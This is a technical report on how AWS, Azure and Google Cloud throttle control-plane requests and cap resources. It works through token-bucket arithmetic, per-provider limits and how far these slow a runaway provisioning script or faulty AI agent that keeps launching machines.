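# Cloud API request throttling as a brake on runaway provisioning scripts and agents

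## Request limits, resource quotas and loops that create machines

Cloud providers rent out computers that a customer's software can order over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all limit how many of these orders an account may send in a given time. Past the limit, the provider refuses the request and returns an error. This is called request throttling. A faulty script or an AI agent (a language model that runs commands on its own) that keeps creating unwanted machines has to use the same interface as everybody else, so throttling limits how fast it can create them. Whether the limit is low enough to be much use depends on how many machines the software can still create within it, and on what the software does after a refusal.

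### Asking for a virtual machine

The interface that receives provisioning requests is called the control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the term to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. In a cloud, the control plane creates, reads, updates, deletes and lists resources, while the data plane provides the resource's actual function. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives the example of a virtual machine, a slice of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. The customer creates it through the control plane and logs in to it through the data plane. Throttling the control plane therefore leaves existing machines running, and the customer keeps paying for them.

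Launching a machine takes the provider a fair amount of work. On EC2, AWS's virtual machine rental service, the control plane has to find a physical host with room, allocate a network interface, prepare a disk, generate credentials and add firewall rules, among other things.

The request can also fail for at least four reasons. First, the principal (the user, role or application identity that sends the request) may not have permission to launch machines, in which case EC2 returns UnauthorizedOperation, one of the codes in AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API*. Second, the account may have sent too many requests recently, in which case EC2 returns RequestLimitExceeded. Third, the account may already have as many machines as its quota allows. pkg.go.dev (2023), a documentation site for the Go programming language, lists two EC2 errors for this: InstanceLimitExceeded for the number of machines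 and VcpuLimitExceeded for the number of virtual CPUs. Fourth, the provider may have run out of hardware. Google Cloud warns that quota does not guarantee that hardware is available. A customer with plenty of quota in a region still cannot create a machine in a zone that has run out, and has to try another zone.

Azure publishes part of the order in which it makes these checks. All control plane requests go to Azure Resource Manager, which, according to Microsoft, authenticates and authorizes each request before forwarding it. Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests* adds that Resource Manager applies its own request limits first. It passes requests that fall under those limits to the resource provider, the service responsible for (say) virtual machines, which then applies further limits. For EC2 and Google's equivalent, Compute Engine, it is safer to assume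 no particular order, so a throttling error there is not evidence that the account has quota left.

Waiting clears a throttling error, but waiting alone does not clear a missing permission or a full quota. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot quota errors*, Compute Engine typically returns HTTP status 403 with the label QUOTA_EXCEEDED when a quota is full. It also returns 403 when it receives too many requests, but with the reason rateLimitExceeded. A program that checks only the status code therefore cannot tell whether waiting will be enough.

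### A cap on speed and a cap on size

A request limit bounds how fast an account changes. A resource quota bounds how large it gets.

Suppose an account may send one launch request per second, each for one machine, and may hold at most 300 machines. A script that never stops launching reaches its 300th machine after five minutes, and the quota blocks the rest. Without the quota, the script would have 3,600 machines after an hour and 86,400 after a day. With the quota but without the request limit, it would get its 300 machines as quickly as the provider could build them. The request limit therefore gives the owner five minutes to notice the script before it reaches the quota's maximum of 300 machines. A script that repeatedly creates and deletes a single machine will not come near the quota, but it can easily exceed the request limit.

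The two caps also stop blocking requests in different ways. Google Cloud describes a customer who has 99 machines under a quota of 100 and asks for ten more. The whole request fails, even though the quota has room for one more machine, and it keeps failing until the customer deletes nine machines or gets a larger quota. A customer who has used up an allowance of 1,000 requests per day only has to wait until the next day.

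Quotas also account for machine size. A 16-CPU machine on Google Cloud needs 16 CPUs of quota in its region, but creating it takes one request, the same as creating the smallest machine available. A request limit is therefore very little help in estimating how much a loop could spend unless one also knows which machines it creates.

The terms are confusing because Google and AWS call both caps quotas. Google's "allocation quota" is what this report calls a resource quota, and its "rate quota" is a request limit. AWS uses "service quotas" for both.

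### The token bucket

EC2 and Azure's newer system both enforce request limits with a token bucket, which is a counter. Each request takes one token, and the provider refuses requests while the bucket is empty. The provider adds tokens at a fixed rate until the bucket is full. The bucket has a burst capacity B, the most tokens it can hold, and a refill rate r, in tokens per second.

From these follows a bound on how many requests the provider can accept. Take any stretch of time lasting T seconds. At its start the bucket holds at most B tokens. During it, at most rT tokens arrive (fewer if the bucket is full for part of the time). Each accepted request uses up one token and the count cannot go below zero, so the number of accepted requests N satisfies

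N ≤ B + rT

A client reaches the bound if it starts with a full bucket and uses each token as soon as it arrives. If the provider adds tokens in one-second steps, an interval can include one more refill than rT accounts for, depending on when the interval starts, but this makes no difference over minutes or hours.

AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* uses DescribeHosts, a read-only request, as an example. Its bucket holds 100 tokens and refills at 20 per second. A client can send 100 requests in one second, which empties the bucket, and then continue at 20 per second indefinitely. If it stops instead, the bucket refills in five seconds (100 ÷ 20).

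With these values, the bound is 100 + 20 × 60 = 1,300 requests in a minute and 100 + 20 × 3,600 = 72,100 in an hour. The initial burst makes up about 8% of the minute's total and 0.14% of the hour's. Burst capacity therefore matters mainly for damage done in the first few seconds, while the refill rate effectively sets the limit for anything that runs overnight.

A runaway loop can also run slowly enough that it is never throttled. A client that sends 15 DescribeHosts requests per second never gets a throttling error, because tokens arrive faster than it uses them. At 30 requests per second, a client drains a full bucket by ten tokens per second, so refusals begin after about ten seconds and then affect one request in three. In general, a client sending s requests per second is throttled after B/(s − r) seconds if s is above r, and never if s is below r. A loop that creates one machine every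 ten seconds is slow compared with these limits, but it still creates 8,640 machines a day.

The bound describes the algorithm, but real systems spread the counting over many servers. Microsoft cautions in its API Management documentation that rate limiting in a distributed system "is never completely accurate", so the results are best read as close estimates.

### Fixed windows and concurrency limits

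A simpler method is to count requests per calendar minute and set the count back to zero when the next minute starts. This is a fixed window, and Compute Engine works this way. In the example in Google Cloud's *Compute Engine rate quotas and system limits*, a project that uses up its allowance at 10:00:15 gets nothing more until 10:01:00. (Google's general overview of quotas gives a slightly different rule, in which the minute starts with the customer's first request.)

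A fixed-window limit can accept up to twice its allowance in a short burst around the boundary between windows. With an allowance of 60 requests per minute, a client can send 60 at 10:00:59 and another 60 at 10:01:00, for a total of 120 within two seconds. A token bucket with B = 60 and r = 1 would accept at most 62 in that time. If L is the allowance and W the window length in seconds, a fixed-window limit accepts at most 2L + (L/W)T requests in T seconds. This is the token bucket bound with B = 2L and r = L/W, so both methods allow the same average rate over a long run.

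A concurrency limit caps how many operations can be in progress at once. Once an account reaches the limit, a new operation can start only when an old one finishes. If the limit is C operations and each takes d seconds, the account can start about C/d operations per second. With C = 20 and 40 seconds per machine, that is 30 machines a minute. If the provider slows down and each machine takes an hour, the same limit allows 20 machines an hour. Google says that some of its create operations can take that long. A concurrency limit therefore tightens by itself when the control plane slows down, unlike a token bucket with a fixed refill rate. According to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine concurrent operation quotas*, Google checks such a limit on every request that creates, changes or deletes a resource, in addition to the count per minute.

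### How a loop runs away

A provisioning loop is a script, controller or agent that repeatedly creates cloud resources without a person approving each step. Many are useful, such as a controller that replaces failed machines. Provisioning loops go wrong in a few typical ways.

One cause of runaway provisioning is a missing or faulty stop condition. AWS publishes a short sample script for launching machines without running into throttling errors. The comment at the top says that the script launches 50 machines, but the code launches 60, because it works in batches of ten and its counter runs from 0 to 5, which makes six batches. Ten extra machines cost little, and this loop does end. A loop that runs until some condition becomes true will keep running if the condition is never met.

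A loop can also start when a failed check triggers another launch. New machines take time to start, and AWS recommends waiting a few minutes before checking whether one is active. If a controller checks every ten seconds and launches a machine whenever it finds none running, and each machine takes three minutes to start, it will have launched about 18 by the time the first one counts as running. AWS also lists "eventual consistency" among the troubleshooting topics for EC2 requests. This means that a change takes a while to show up everywhere, so a list of machines requested straight after a launch may lack the new one. These delays are temporary, but if the check can never succeed, because it covers the wrong region or because every machine crashes on starting, the launches continue indefinitely.

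The last is an agent that repeats a step it has wrongly classed as failed. EC2 usually replies to a launch request before finishing the work, and the operation can time out afterwards. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* acknowledges that this makes it hard to know whether a request succeeded, and that a customer who retries to be sure may end up with more resources than intended. To prevent this, the client can attach its own token to the launch request (an identifying string, unrelated to the tokens in the bucket), and EC2 will, in AWS's words, "ignore the second and subsequent requests that have the same token". This works only if the retry carries the same string, so an agent that generates a new one for each attempt launches another machine each time.

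In all of these cases, the loop sends valid requests under an identity that has permission to send them. Each request on its own looks the same as one from a customer who wants the machine.

### Why providers throttle

AWS says it throttles EC2 requests to help the service's performance and to ensure fair usage for all customers. Google also cites fairness and preventing overload, and adds, speaking of all three of its kinds of quota together, that they help customers manage their own resources. AWS's *REL05-BP02 Throttle requests*, a page of general advice for people who build services, lists the dangers as sudden customer traffic, flooding attacks and retry storms, in which many clients repeat failed requests at once.

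In its account of an October 2012 outage, AWS (2012) wrote that it throttles requests to protect its services from callers who put excess load on them, intentionally or not. Its example was "a runaway application that naively retries a request as fast as possible" when it gets no positive result. That application burdens AWS, but its requests are failing, so it may not be creating any machines. A loop whose launches all succeed, at a pace the control plane can handle, is a different problem because it costs the customer money without overloading AWS.

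AWS's *Service Limits* (2020) says that limits protect service endpoints and guard against unexpected excessive provisioning and "malicious actions intended to increase your bill", but it does not say which kind of limit serves which purpose. AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* says that quotas are meant to stop customers from accidentally provisioning more than they need, while limits on request rates are meant to protect services from abuse. By that division, resource quotas are the limits that guard against an oversized bill. A provider choosing a refill rate for launch requests has to consider how many launches its control plane can handle, which has no particular connection with how many a given customer can afford.

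## How AWS, Google Cloud and Azure count management requests

How much a request limit slows a provisioning loop depends on what the provider counts. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud differ on whether they count requests per user or for the whole account, and on whether they count launches together with deletions and status checks or separately.

### Amazon EC2

EC2 keeps a separate token bucket for each account, region and action. An action is a type of request, such as RunInstances, which launches machines, or DescribeInstances, which lists them. A script that empties the RunInstances bucket in Ireland can still list the machines there, and it still has a full RunInstances bucket in Frankfurt. Every other user and program in the account shares these buckets, whether their requests come from the web console, command line tools or third-party applications.

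Most actions belong to a category, for which AWS sets a burst capacity and a refill rate:

- Requests that only read data have buckets of 100 tokens that refill at 20 per second.
- Seven common read requests, including DescribeInstances and DescribeVolumes, use a smaller bucket (50 tokens, 10 per second) if the client asks for everything at once, with no filter and no division into pages.
- Read requests from the EC2 web console have their own buckets, with 100 tokens and 10 per second.
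- Requests that create, modify or delete something have 50 tokens and 5 per second.
- "Resource-intensive" requests, such as changes to firewall rules, also have 50 tokens and 5 per second. AWS describes this limit as lower than the one for other changes, but the values in its table are the same.

More than a hundred actions, including RunInstances, have their own values. The RunInstances bucket holds 5 tokens and refills at 2 per second. An account can therefore send at most 125 launch requests in a minute and 7,205 in an hour in each region, by the bound B + rT. EC2 also counts the machines in a second bucket, since one request can launch many. StartInstances, which restarts stopped machines, has the same values as RunInstances. TerminateInstances, which deletes machines, has a bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 5 per second.

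These values appear in AWS's documentation for both its European Sovereign Cloud and its China regions. For the standard regions, AWS's sample launch script is based on the same refill of two launch requests per second, and an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, uses a bucket of 50 requests and a refill of 10 per second for DescribeInstances. By that answer's calculation, a client sending 50 requests per second gets 140 accepted in ten seconds, with 50 in the first second and 10 in each of the other nine.

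Besides RunInstances, a program can launch machines with RequestSpotInstances, which asks for spot instances, cheaper machines that AWS can take back. This is one of the resource-intensive actions with a bucket of 50 tokens that refills at 5 per second, so a program that used both actions could send seven launch requests per second indefinitely. CreateFleet, which launches a group of machines of different types, has no entry of its own in AWS's table, which implies that it should also get 50 and 5. However, RunsOn's *Rate limits and scale*, the documentation of a product that launches EC2 machines for software build jobs, gives the default rate for both RunInstances and CreateFleet as "usually 2". The exact figure is best checked for each account in Service Quotas, AWS's tool for viewing limits, where AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Service Limits Explorer* shows bucket capacities and refill rates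 among the EC2 entries.

AWS may have started separating allowances by action fairly recently. In July 2024 it still described a single allowance of 100 tokens for all Describe requests, so a program that listed disks too often would also have blocked requests to list machines.

According to AWS, requests that its own services make on a customer's behalf do not count against the customer's allowance, but requests from third-party services do. One such AWS service is Auto Scaling, which keeps a chosen number of machines running in a group and replaces those that fail. If every machine in a group crashes on starting, the service keeps launching replacements, and presumably none of those launches counts against the account's RunInstances bucket. AWS may well slow them down by some means other than the limits listed here.

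Karpenter is a program that adds and removes machines in a computing cluster. *Monitoring Amazon EC2 API Usage*, part of its documentation, gives the HTTP status of a RequestLimitExceeded error as 503. That status normally means a service is unavailable, so an operator who sees only the number could mistake throttling for an outage.

### Azure

Azure counts a request in Resource Manager and then again in the resource provider. Resource Manager's bucket for writes (requests that create or change something) holds 200 tokens and refills at 10 per second. Deletes have a separate bucket with the same values, and the bucket for reads holds 250 tokens and refills at 25 per second. These limits apply per subscription (Azure's unit for grouping and billing resources), per principal and per region. Microsoft says free and trial customers may get lower limits.

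Unlike on EC2, a runaway script in Resource Manager therefore cannot use up the allowance of a colleague who uses a different identity. But a script with access to several identities has a separate allowance for each. Microsoft caps the total for all principals at 15 times the individual limit. For writes, that total is 3,000 tokens, refilled at 150 per second.

Azure's resource providers have their own limits. Microsoft's *Compute throttling limits* describes a bucket of 1,500 tokens per region for each subscription to create virtual machines, with a refill of 500 per minute. Updates and deletions have separate buckets of the same size. Azure adds each minute's tokens all at once, whereas EC2 adds tokens every second. An Azure client that has run out may have to wait most of a minute before it can send another 500 requests in quick succession.

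Resource Manager counts requests by the region of the user who sends them, while the resource provider counts them by the region of the resource. A script that runs in one place and creates machines in five regions therefore draws on one write bucket in Resource Manager but five in the compute provider.

The compute provider also limits requests for each machine, allowing 12 and then 4 per minute. The limit covers both creation and updates, so a faulty script that keeps trying to create one named machine should reach it after a dozen attempts. It will not stop a script that runs up a bill by creating machines under a new name each time.

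An Azure virtual machine needs a network interface, which a script often creates first with a separate request to the network provider. Microsoft limits that provider to 1,000 writes and deletes per five minutes, or 200 per minute on average. This is lower than the compute provider's limit of 500 machine creations per minute and the 600 writes per minute that Resource Manager accepts from one principal. A long-running loop that gives every machine a new interface would therefore settle at about 200 machines per minute in a region. The network limit may not slow a loop in the same way if the loop reuses existing interfaces or has the compute provider create them as part of the machine.

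It is somewhat unclear who shares the resource providers' limits. Microsoft's overview of throttling says that the providers count requests per principal and per hour, but its compute documentation describes counts per subscription and per minute. The compute documentation is more detailed and probably the better guide.

Azure answers a request over the limit with HTTP status 429 and a Retry-After value, the number of seconds to wait. If the client retries too early, Azure refuses the request and sends a new value. Successful responses also carry a header with the number of requests remaining, so a program can slow down before it reaches the limit. The network provider also returns 429 when another operation has locked the resource, and only the details of the response distinguish this from throttling.

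### Azure's move to token buckets

Azure's older system had a much lower write limit. It allowed each principal 1,200 writes, 12,000 reads and 15,000 deletes per hour in a subscription. Each instance of Resource Manager applied these limits separately, and every region has several instances. A customer's requests were usually spread across instances, so the real allowance was higher than the published one and depended on how many instances handled them. Microsoft gives this inconsistency as its reason for counting per region instead.

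Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2024) announced the new system in March and said it raised the limits to roughly 30 times their old level for writes, 7.5 times for reads and 2.4 times for deletes. These figures follow from the refill rates alone. For example, ten writes per second is 36,000 per hour, which is 30 times the old limit of 1,200.

These figures also overstate the increase a little, because they compare the new limits for a whole region with the old limits for a single instance. If three instances had shared a customer's requests evenly, the customer could have sent 3,600 writes and 45,000 deletes per hour under the old system. The new limit of 36,000 per hour for each type of request is ten times higher for writes but a fifth lower for deletes.

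The new limits restrain a runaway loop less than the old ones did. Under the old limits, a principal could delete 12.5 times as fast as it could write at any one instance. The new limits allow both at the same rate, and a loop that creates resources can make 30 times as many write requests as before, or somewhat fewer given that the old limits applied to each instance separately.

Azure's new throttling system lets ordinary automation send more writes. Azure Service Operator's *ARM Throttling* describes a controller that repeatedly compares Azure resources with a written specification and sends a write request for each one. With a check every 15 minutes, 150 resources were enough to reach the old limit, which the document gives as 600 writes per hour, half of Microsoft's figure. For the new system, it gives the correct rate of 10 writes per second but then uses an hourly total of 6,000 instead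 of 36,000. It calls throttling very likely for a controller that checks 2,000 resources every five minutes and so sends 24,000 writes per hour. That is fewer than seven writes per second, so by Microsoft's figures Resource Manager should accept them all as long as the controller spreads them out.

In May 2026 Microsoft still described the migration as under way. It intends to move every subscription eventually, and customers cannot opt out. Customers can tell from Azure's responses whether a subscription has moved. After the move, a response header shows the requests remaining per minute instead of per hour, and Retry-After values are at most one minute instead of five.

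### Google Compute Engine

Google counts requests per project, its unit for grouping resources, and keeps a separate count in each region for regional resources. Requests from the console, the command line tool and service accounts (identities for programs) share the same allowance. A runaway script can therefore block requests from other users and programs, as on EC2.

Google Cloud counts more kinds of requests together than EC2 does. It has been merging its many older rate quotas into a few broad ones with higher limits. The new scheme has one quota for regional reads and another for most regional writes. In the older scheme, a quota called "Queries" covers creating machines, deleting them and updating disks, along with a few read requests, such as listing the machines in a managed group. Creation and deletion share a quota in both schemes, so a loop that uses it up also blocks deletions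 until the next minute, whereas EC2 would still accept them.

As with any fixed window, up to twice the allowance can get through around the start of a minute. Because the minute begins at the same moment for the whole project, all programs that have hit the quota can resume at once, which doesn't happen with a token bucket. If they all try to, they may use up the new allowance within seconds.

Google's documentation lists the general read and write quotas by name but doesn't give their default values, so customers have to look up their own project's figures on the Quotas page of the console. It gives numbers only for a few special cases, such as 36 requests per minute for changing the metadata that all machines in a project share. Unlike EC2 and Azure, Google Cloud therefore has no official default from which to calculate a loop's speed.

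By default, Google Cloud allows each project 500 concurrent operations of each type per region. A few types, including creating and deleting a machine, have different limits that Google does not publish. The default applies to stopping a machine, so if each stop takes a minute, a project can stop about 500 machines per minute in a region.

Exceeding either limit returns HTTP status 403 with the reason rateLimitExceeded. For the concurrency limit, the response also contains the code CONCURRENT_OPERATIONS_QUOTA_EXCEEDED, but Google's logs omit the code and show only "Rate Limit Exceeded". Someone relying on the logs may be unable to tell whether a loop sent too many requests or had too many operations running.

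### Reads and status polling

All three providers count most reads separately from changes and usually allow more reads. EC2's sustained rates, for example, allow ten filtered reads for every launch request. The main reason is that a read, such as a status check, only has to look up a record, which is far less work than a launch. AWS sets its lowest limits for the actions that take the most time and resources, and Microsoft also bases its compute limits on how much work a request causes. Software also reads much more often than it makes changes, since one launch may lead to dozens of status checks.

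Listing many machines takes more work than looking up one, so lists have tighter limits. Azure's compute provider allows 8,000 requests per minute for information on single machines but only 300 per minute for lists of machines, fewer than the 500 machines a subscription may create in the same minute. On Google Cloud, a list request whose filter leaves out more than 10,000 resources also counts against a separate limit of 750,000 filtered-out resources per region per minute. If each list leaves out 50,000 resources, that allows 15 lists per minute.

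A loop can exhaust its read allowance by polling, or repeatedly checking whether something has finished. For example, suppose a script launches two EC2 machines per second, the most that RunInstances accepts over time if each request is for one machine. If each machine takes three minutes to start and the script checks each one separately every ten seconds, 360 machines are starting at any time, and the script sends 36 status requests per second when EC2 accepts only 20.

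A much slower loop also exhausts the limit on status requests if its machines never pass the check. A script that launches one machine every ten seconds stays well below the launch limit. But if every machine crashes and the script keeps checking all of them every ten seconds, it will have 200 machines to check after 33 minutes. That takes 20 requests per second, the full refill rate. The bucket empties about two minutes later, and EC2 starts refusing status requests.

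A script that exhausts its read limit can still launch machines, because RunInstances has its own bucket. It may even launch more of them if it takes a refused status request to mean that a machine is missing and launches a replacement. It then has one more machine to check.

Azure limits this kind of polling somewhat better. Its compute provider accepts an initial 36 reads of one machine and then 12 per minute, so a script that checks a single machine every second is soon refused without using up the subscription's allowance. A similar limit of 45 and then 15 per minute applies to checks on whether an operation has finished. But a script that checks 125 machines 12 times a minute sends 1,500 reads per minute, the most that Resource Manager allows one principal over time. The compute provider's limit of 8,000 per minute hardly matters to such a script, because sustaining that rate takes at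 least six principals. Microsoft also lists programs that read performance metrics as a common cause of throttling, and recommends a newer request that covers many resources at once.

The usual advice on AWS is to make requests less often. AWS suggests lengthening the interval between checks, or having its EventBridge service send a notification when a machine changes state so the program doesn't have to check. AWS re:Post's *How do I keep my Auto Scaling API calls from being throttled?* tells customers to confirm that their application makes only necessary calls before they request a higher limit.

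### Asking for a higher limit

AWS customers ask for higher limits by opening a support case that names each action and region, describes what they need the API calls for, and gives the hour when throttling was worst. AWS recommends asking for at most three times the current limit in one case, and raising the refill rate before the burst capacity. Large increases seem to be routine for some customers. RunsOn suggests raising RunInstances from 2 calls per second to 4, 10 or 20, depending on how many build jobs a customer runs. Under AWS's recommendation, going from 2 to 20 would take three increases.

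Google Cloud customers can request an adjustment to their limits in the console, but some system limits are fixed, including one on all regional reads and writes combined. Microsoft's documentation of the Resource Manager and compute limits describes no procedure for raising them. The Azure Service Operator documentation recommends checking resources less often or dividing them among several subscriptions, each of which has its own limits.

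A higher rate limit on EC2 or Google Cloud applies to everything in the account or project. If a company raises its RunInstances limit to 20 requests per second for its build system, a faulty script elsewhere in the same account and region can also send 20 launch requests per second, ten times the default.

### The limits compared

The table gives default values. "Everyone" means all users and programs in an AWS account, an Azure subscription or a Google Cloud project.

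| What the provider counts | Burst | Sustained rate | Who shares the allowance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC2: RunInstances | 5 | 2 per second | Everyone, per region | RequestLimitExceeded (HTTP 503) |
| EC2: most other changes, each action separately | 50 | 5 per second | Everyone, per region | RequestLimitExceeded (HTTP 503) |
| EC2: most reads, each action separately | 100 | 20 per second | Everyone, per region | RequestLimitExceeded (HTTP 503) |
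| EC2: DescribeInstances without filter or pages | 50 | 10 per second | Everyone, per region | RequestLimitExceeded (HTTP 503) |
| Azure Resource Manager: writes | 200 | 10 per second | One principal, per subscription and region; 15 times as much for all principals together | HTTP 429 with Retry-After |
| Azure Resource Manager: reads | 250 | 25 per second | As for writes | HTTP 429 with Retry-After |
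| Azure compute: creating machines | 1,500 | 500 per minute | Everyone, per region | HTTP 429 |
| Azure compute: listing machines | 900 | 300 per minute | Everyone, per region | HTTP 429 |
| Azure network: writes and deletes | 1,000 | 1,000 per five minutes | Everyone, per region | HTTP 429 |
| Compute Engine: regional writes, including deletions | Up to twice the quota around the start of a minute | The quota per minute; no published default | Everyone, per region | HTTP 403 rateLimitExceeded |
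| Compute Engine: operations in progress | 500 for most types; no published default for creating or deleting machines | Depends on how long each operation takes | Everyone, per region | HTTP 403 rateLimitExceeded |

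## Single requests that create many machines

A launch request can ask for more than one machine. If each request can create up to k machines, N accepted requests can create up to k × N, and k is 1,000 or more for some kinds of request. When k is that large, a limit on requests does little to slow a provisioning loop unless the provider also counts machines toward a limit.

### EC2's second bucket

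EC2 limits machines as well as requests for four actions. Each action has a second token bucket, from which a request takes one token per machine. AWS calls this resource rate limiting. Each of these second buckets holds 1,000 tokens. They refill at 2 tokens per second for RunInstances and StartInstances, and at 20 per second for StopInstances and TerminateInstances.

A launch needs tokens from both RunInstances buckets. In AWS's example, a customer can launch 1,000 machines at once with one request for 1,000 or four requests for 250 each. Either way, this empties the machine bucket, and the customer can then launch two machines per second, with one request for two or two requests for one each.

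Bulk calls (single requests that create many machines) speed up a loop on EC2 only at the start. The machine bucket allows at most 1,000 + 2T machines in T seconds. A loop that launches one machine per request can send 5 + 2T requests in the same time, so it is never more than 995 machines behind. Without the machine bucket, five requests for 1,000 machines each would create 5,000 machines in the first second, and two more such requests could follow every second.

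An empty machine bucket takes 500 seconds to refill, a little over eight minutes. If a script requests 1,000 machines when the bucket holds only 400 tokens, EC2 probably rejects the whole request, because AWS says it limits an action when the bucket "has not yet refilled to support the next API request". But if a script requests 1,000 machines every ten minutes, the bucket is full each time, so the script never gets a throttling error. It adds 6,000 machines per hour until the account reaches its resource quota.

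StartInstances has its own machine bucket, so an account with 1,000 stopped machines could restart all of them and launch 1,000 new ones in the same second.

### Google's bulk creation

Google Cloud counts a bulk call as one request, however many machines it creates. *About bulk creation of VMs* sets a maximum of 5,000 machines per call, all identical except for their names, and lists "Minimize consumption of API rate limits" as the first advantage. Google contrasts this with batching, in which a program sends many single-machine requests in one message and each machine still counts as a request. Creating 5,000 machines by batching therefore uses 5,000 requests instead of one.

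Letting a single request create 5,000 machines is sensible for customers who want that many. But a faulty script could then order 5,000 machines every minute by sending one request per minute, which is unlikely to exceed any rate quota.

A concurrency limit does slow such a script. Google Cloud's description of bulk creation states that a customer can have at most 8,000 machines being created at once, though Google's general list of concurrency limits gives no figure for creating machines. Bulk calls and ordinary creation requests share this limit. A script could send one call for 5,000 machines and another for 3,000, but would then have to wait for some of them to finish before creating more. If each machine takes 40 seconds to create, the limit allows 200 machines per second (8,000 ÷ 40), a hundred times EC2's sustained rate.

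At that speed most projects would run out of resource quota almost immediately. Google Cloud's *Create VMs in bulk* describes an optional minimum count that determines what happens next. If the customer leaves it out, the minimum equals the number requested, and Google creates nothing unless it can create every machine. A script that asks for 5,000 machines in a project with room for 300 should therefore get none. If the minimum is 1, Google creates as many as it can, and the script should get about 300.

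Google Cloud requires no separate permission for bulk creation, so an identity that can create single machines can generally create them in bulk too. The number of machines is a single value in the request, and if an agent mistakenly writes 5000 instead of 50, the request is still valid.

### Azure scale sets

A scale set is a group of Azure virtual machines that the customer creates and resizes as a single resource. Microsoft's *Virtual Machine Scale Sets and placement groups* gives a maximum of 1,000 machines for the older of the two kinds of scale set, or 600 if the customer supplies their own disk image. Microsoft also gives a maximum of 1,000 for the newer kind, which it recommends for new work.

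According to Microsoft, the compute provider lets a subscription create 375 scale sets in a region at once and then 125 per minute, compared with 1,500 single machines and then 500 per minute. But a set can hold 1,000 machines, so in theory the limit allows 375,000 machines at once and then 125,000 per minute, 250 times the figures for single machines. Resource Manager's limit on writes, an average of 600 per minute for one principal, hardly changes this.

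No ordinary subscription could create that many machines. Microsoft notes that even one large scale set may require a higher quota for virtual CPUs. Azure may also have request limits that count the machines inside a set. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting API throttling errors* describes a response header that gives the number of tokens a request used. The number is usually 1, but Microsoft says that batch requests, such as those that resize a scale set, "can charge multiple counts". Its sample response for deleting a scale set also lists the remaining allowance under two policies, VMScaleSetBatchedVMRequests and VmssQueuedVMOperations, which seem from their names to count work on individual machines.

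Azure also counts machines, although Microsoft's table of compute limits doesn't include either policy and the text around it describes one token per request. AWS publishes the size and refill rate of its machine buckets, so a customer can calculate the effect in advance. An Azure customer would have to read the header after each request.

A script can also enlarge an existing set, which counts as an update. The subscription's allowance for updates is larger (1,500 in a burst, then 500 per minute), but each set accepts only 12 in a burst, then 4 per minute. A loop that adds one machine at a time to the same set soon slows to four machines per minute. A loop that adds 100 at a time can take an empty set to 1,000 machines with ten requests, which is within the burst of 12.

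### Fleets

A fleet is a group of machines of several types and prices. The customer specifies a target capacity, and the provider chooses which machines to launch. AWS's *Quotas for EC2 Fleet and Spot Fleet* lists a maximum target of 10,000 for one fleet and 100,000 for all fleets in a region, and Microsoft lists the same limits for Azure Compute Fleet. Both companies also apply their usual machine quotas to fleets. If the account's other quotas allow it, ten requests are enough to reach the regional maximum.

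It is unclear whether a fleet request on EC2 draws on the bucket of 1,000 machines. AWS's table of machine buckets lists RunInstances, StartInstances, StopInstances and TerminateInstances, but not CreateFleet. A customer who wanted to start 2,000 machines with one fleet request asked on AWS's support forum whether EC2 would start only 1,000 and make them wait for the rest (*ec2 throttling and batch operations*).

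If fleets draw on the same token bucket as RunInstances, a fleet of 10,000 machines takes at least 75 minutes to fill, since the first 1,000 tokens are available at once and the other 9,000 arrive at two per second. If they don't, the only published limits on a fleet's growth are its maximum size and the account's resource quotas. A cautious owner should assume that fleets can grow faster than the RunInstances limits suggest.

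Microsoft advertises that Compute Fleet can deploy up to 10,000 machines with a single API call, and lists a "Fire & Forget-it" model among its features. The description gives no request limits for fleets. Azure also has a newer operation for launching machines in bulk. Microsoft's *LaunchBulkInstancesOperationProperties interface* shows that customers can specify the order size in machines or virtual CPUs. Pulumi's *BulkAction* (2026), documentation for a tool that manages cloud resources from code, lists a February 2026 preview version of the operation, so its limits may well change.

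### Services that launch machines for the customer

Instead of making a bulk call, a script can often just raise the desired size of a group of machines, and a service run by the provider then sends the launch requests. AWS Auto Scaling groups and Google's equivalent, managed instance groups, work this way. If a script raises an Auto Scaling group's desired size from 10 to 500, the service launches 490 machines, although the script has sent only one request and hasn't called RunInstances.

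AWS throttles requests to EC2 Auto Scaling separately from requests to EC2. According to AWS re:Post, all EC2 Auto Scaling requests share one allowance, and a program that exceeds it gets a "Rate Exceeded" error. The allowance limits how often a script can resize its groups, but not how large each change is. An account can have up to 500 groups per region by default, according to AWS's *Quotas for Auto Scaling resources and groups*, so a script can spread its launches over many groups.

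An Auto Scaling group's launches are presumably exempt from the account's RunInstances limits, like other requests from AWS's own services. AWS doesn't confirm this in its descriptions of the Auto Scaling limits, where it warns only that quotas for EC2 and other services can affect a group.

The AWS help page *How can I resolve API throttling or "Rate Exceeded" errors* gives a slight reason for doubt. AWS tells customers of Elastic Beanstalk, a service that runs web applications on EC2 machines, to look up RequestLimitExceeded errors in the account's audit log and check the service and client software recorded for each one. These errors may have little to do with launches, however, because AWS then advises them to check for excessive status requests.

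In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines, a component called a node autoscaler adds machines when programs are waiting for room. A faulty script that tells Kubernetes to run 5,000 copies of a program sends no request to the cloud's control plane, but the autoscaler may respond by ordering hundreds of machines.

On Azure, the autoscaler's requests count against the customer's limits. Microsoft warns that a cluster that uses an autoscaler, or that often grows and shrinks, can send enough requests to exceed the subscription's limit. In Microsoft's sample error, Azure had counted 2,208 requests against a limit of 1,800. Those requests were for information about scale sets, so the example shows that an autoscaler can exceed a limit on reads, but not that Azure would have refused to create more machines. Karpenter's requests to EC2 should also count against the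 customer's account limits, because the customer runs Karpenter.

Deploying an infrastructure template, a file that describes the resources a customer wants, can also create many machines at once. Microsoft's example template for a large scale set specifies the number of machines with the line "capacity": 1000. Changing that number from 10 to 1,000 is a small edit that a reviewer could easily miss. Azure limits the older kind of scale set to 100 machines by default, and a template must turn off a setting called singlePlacementGroup to exceed that limit. Microsoft's web portal turns the setting off automatically when a user enters more than 100, so this safeguard mostly protects people who write templates by hand.

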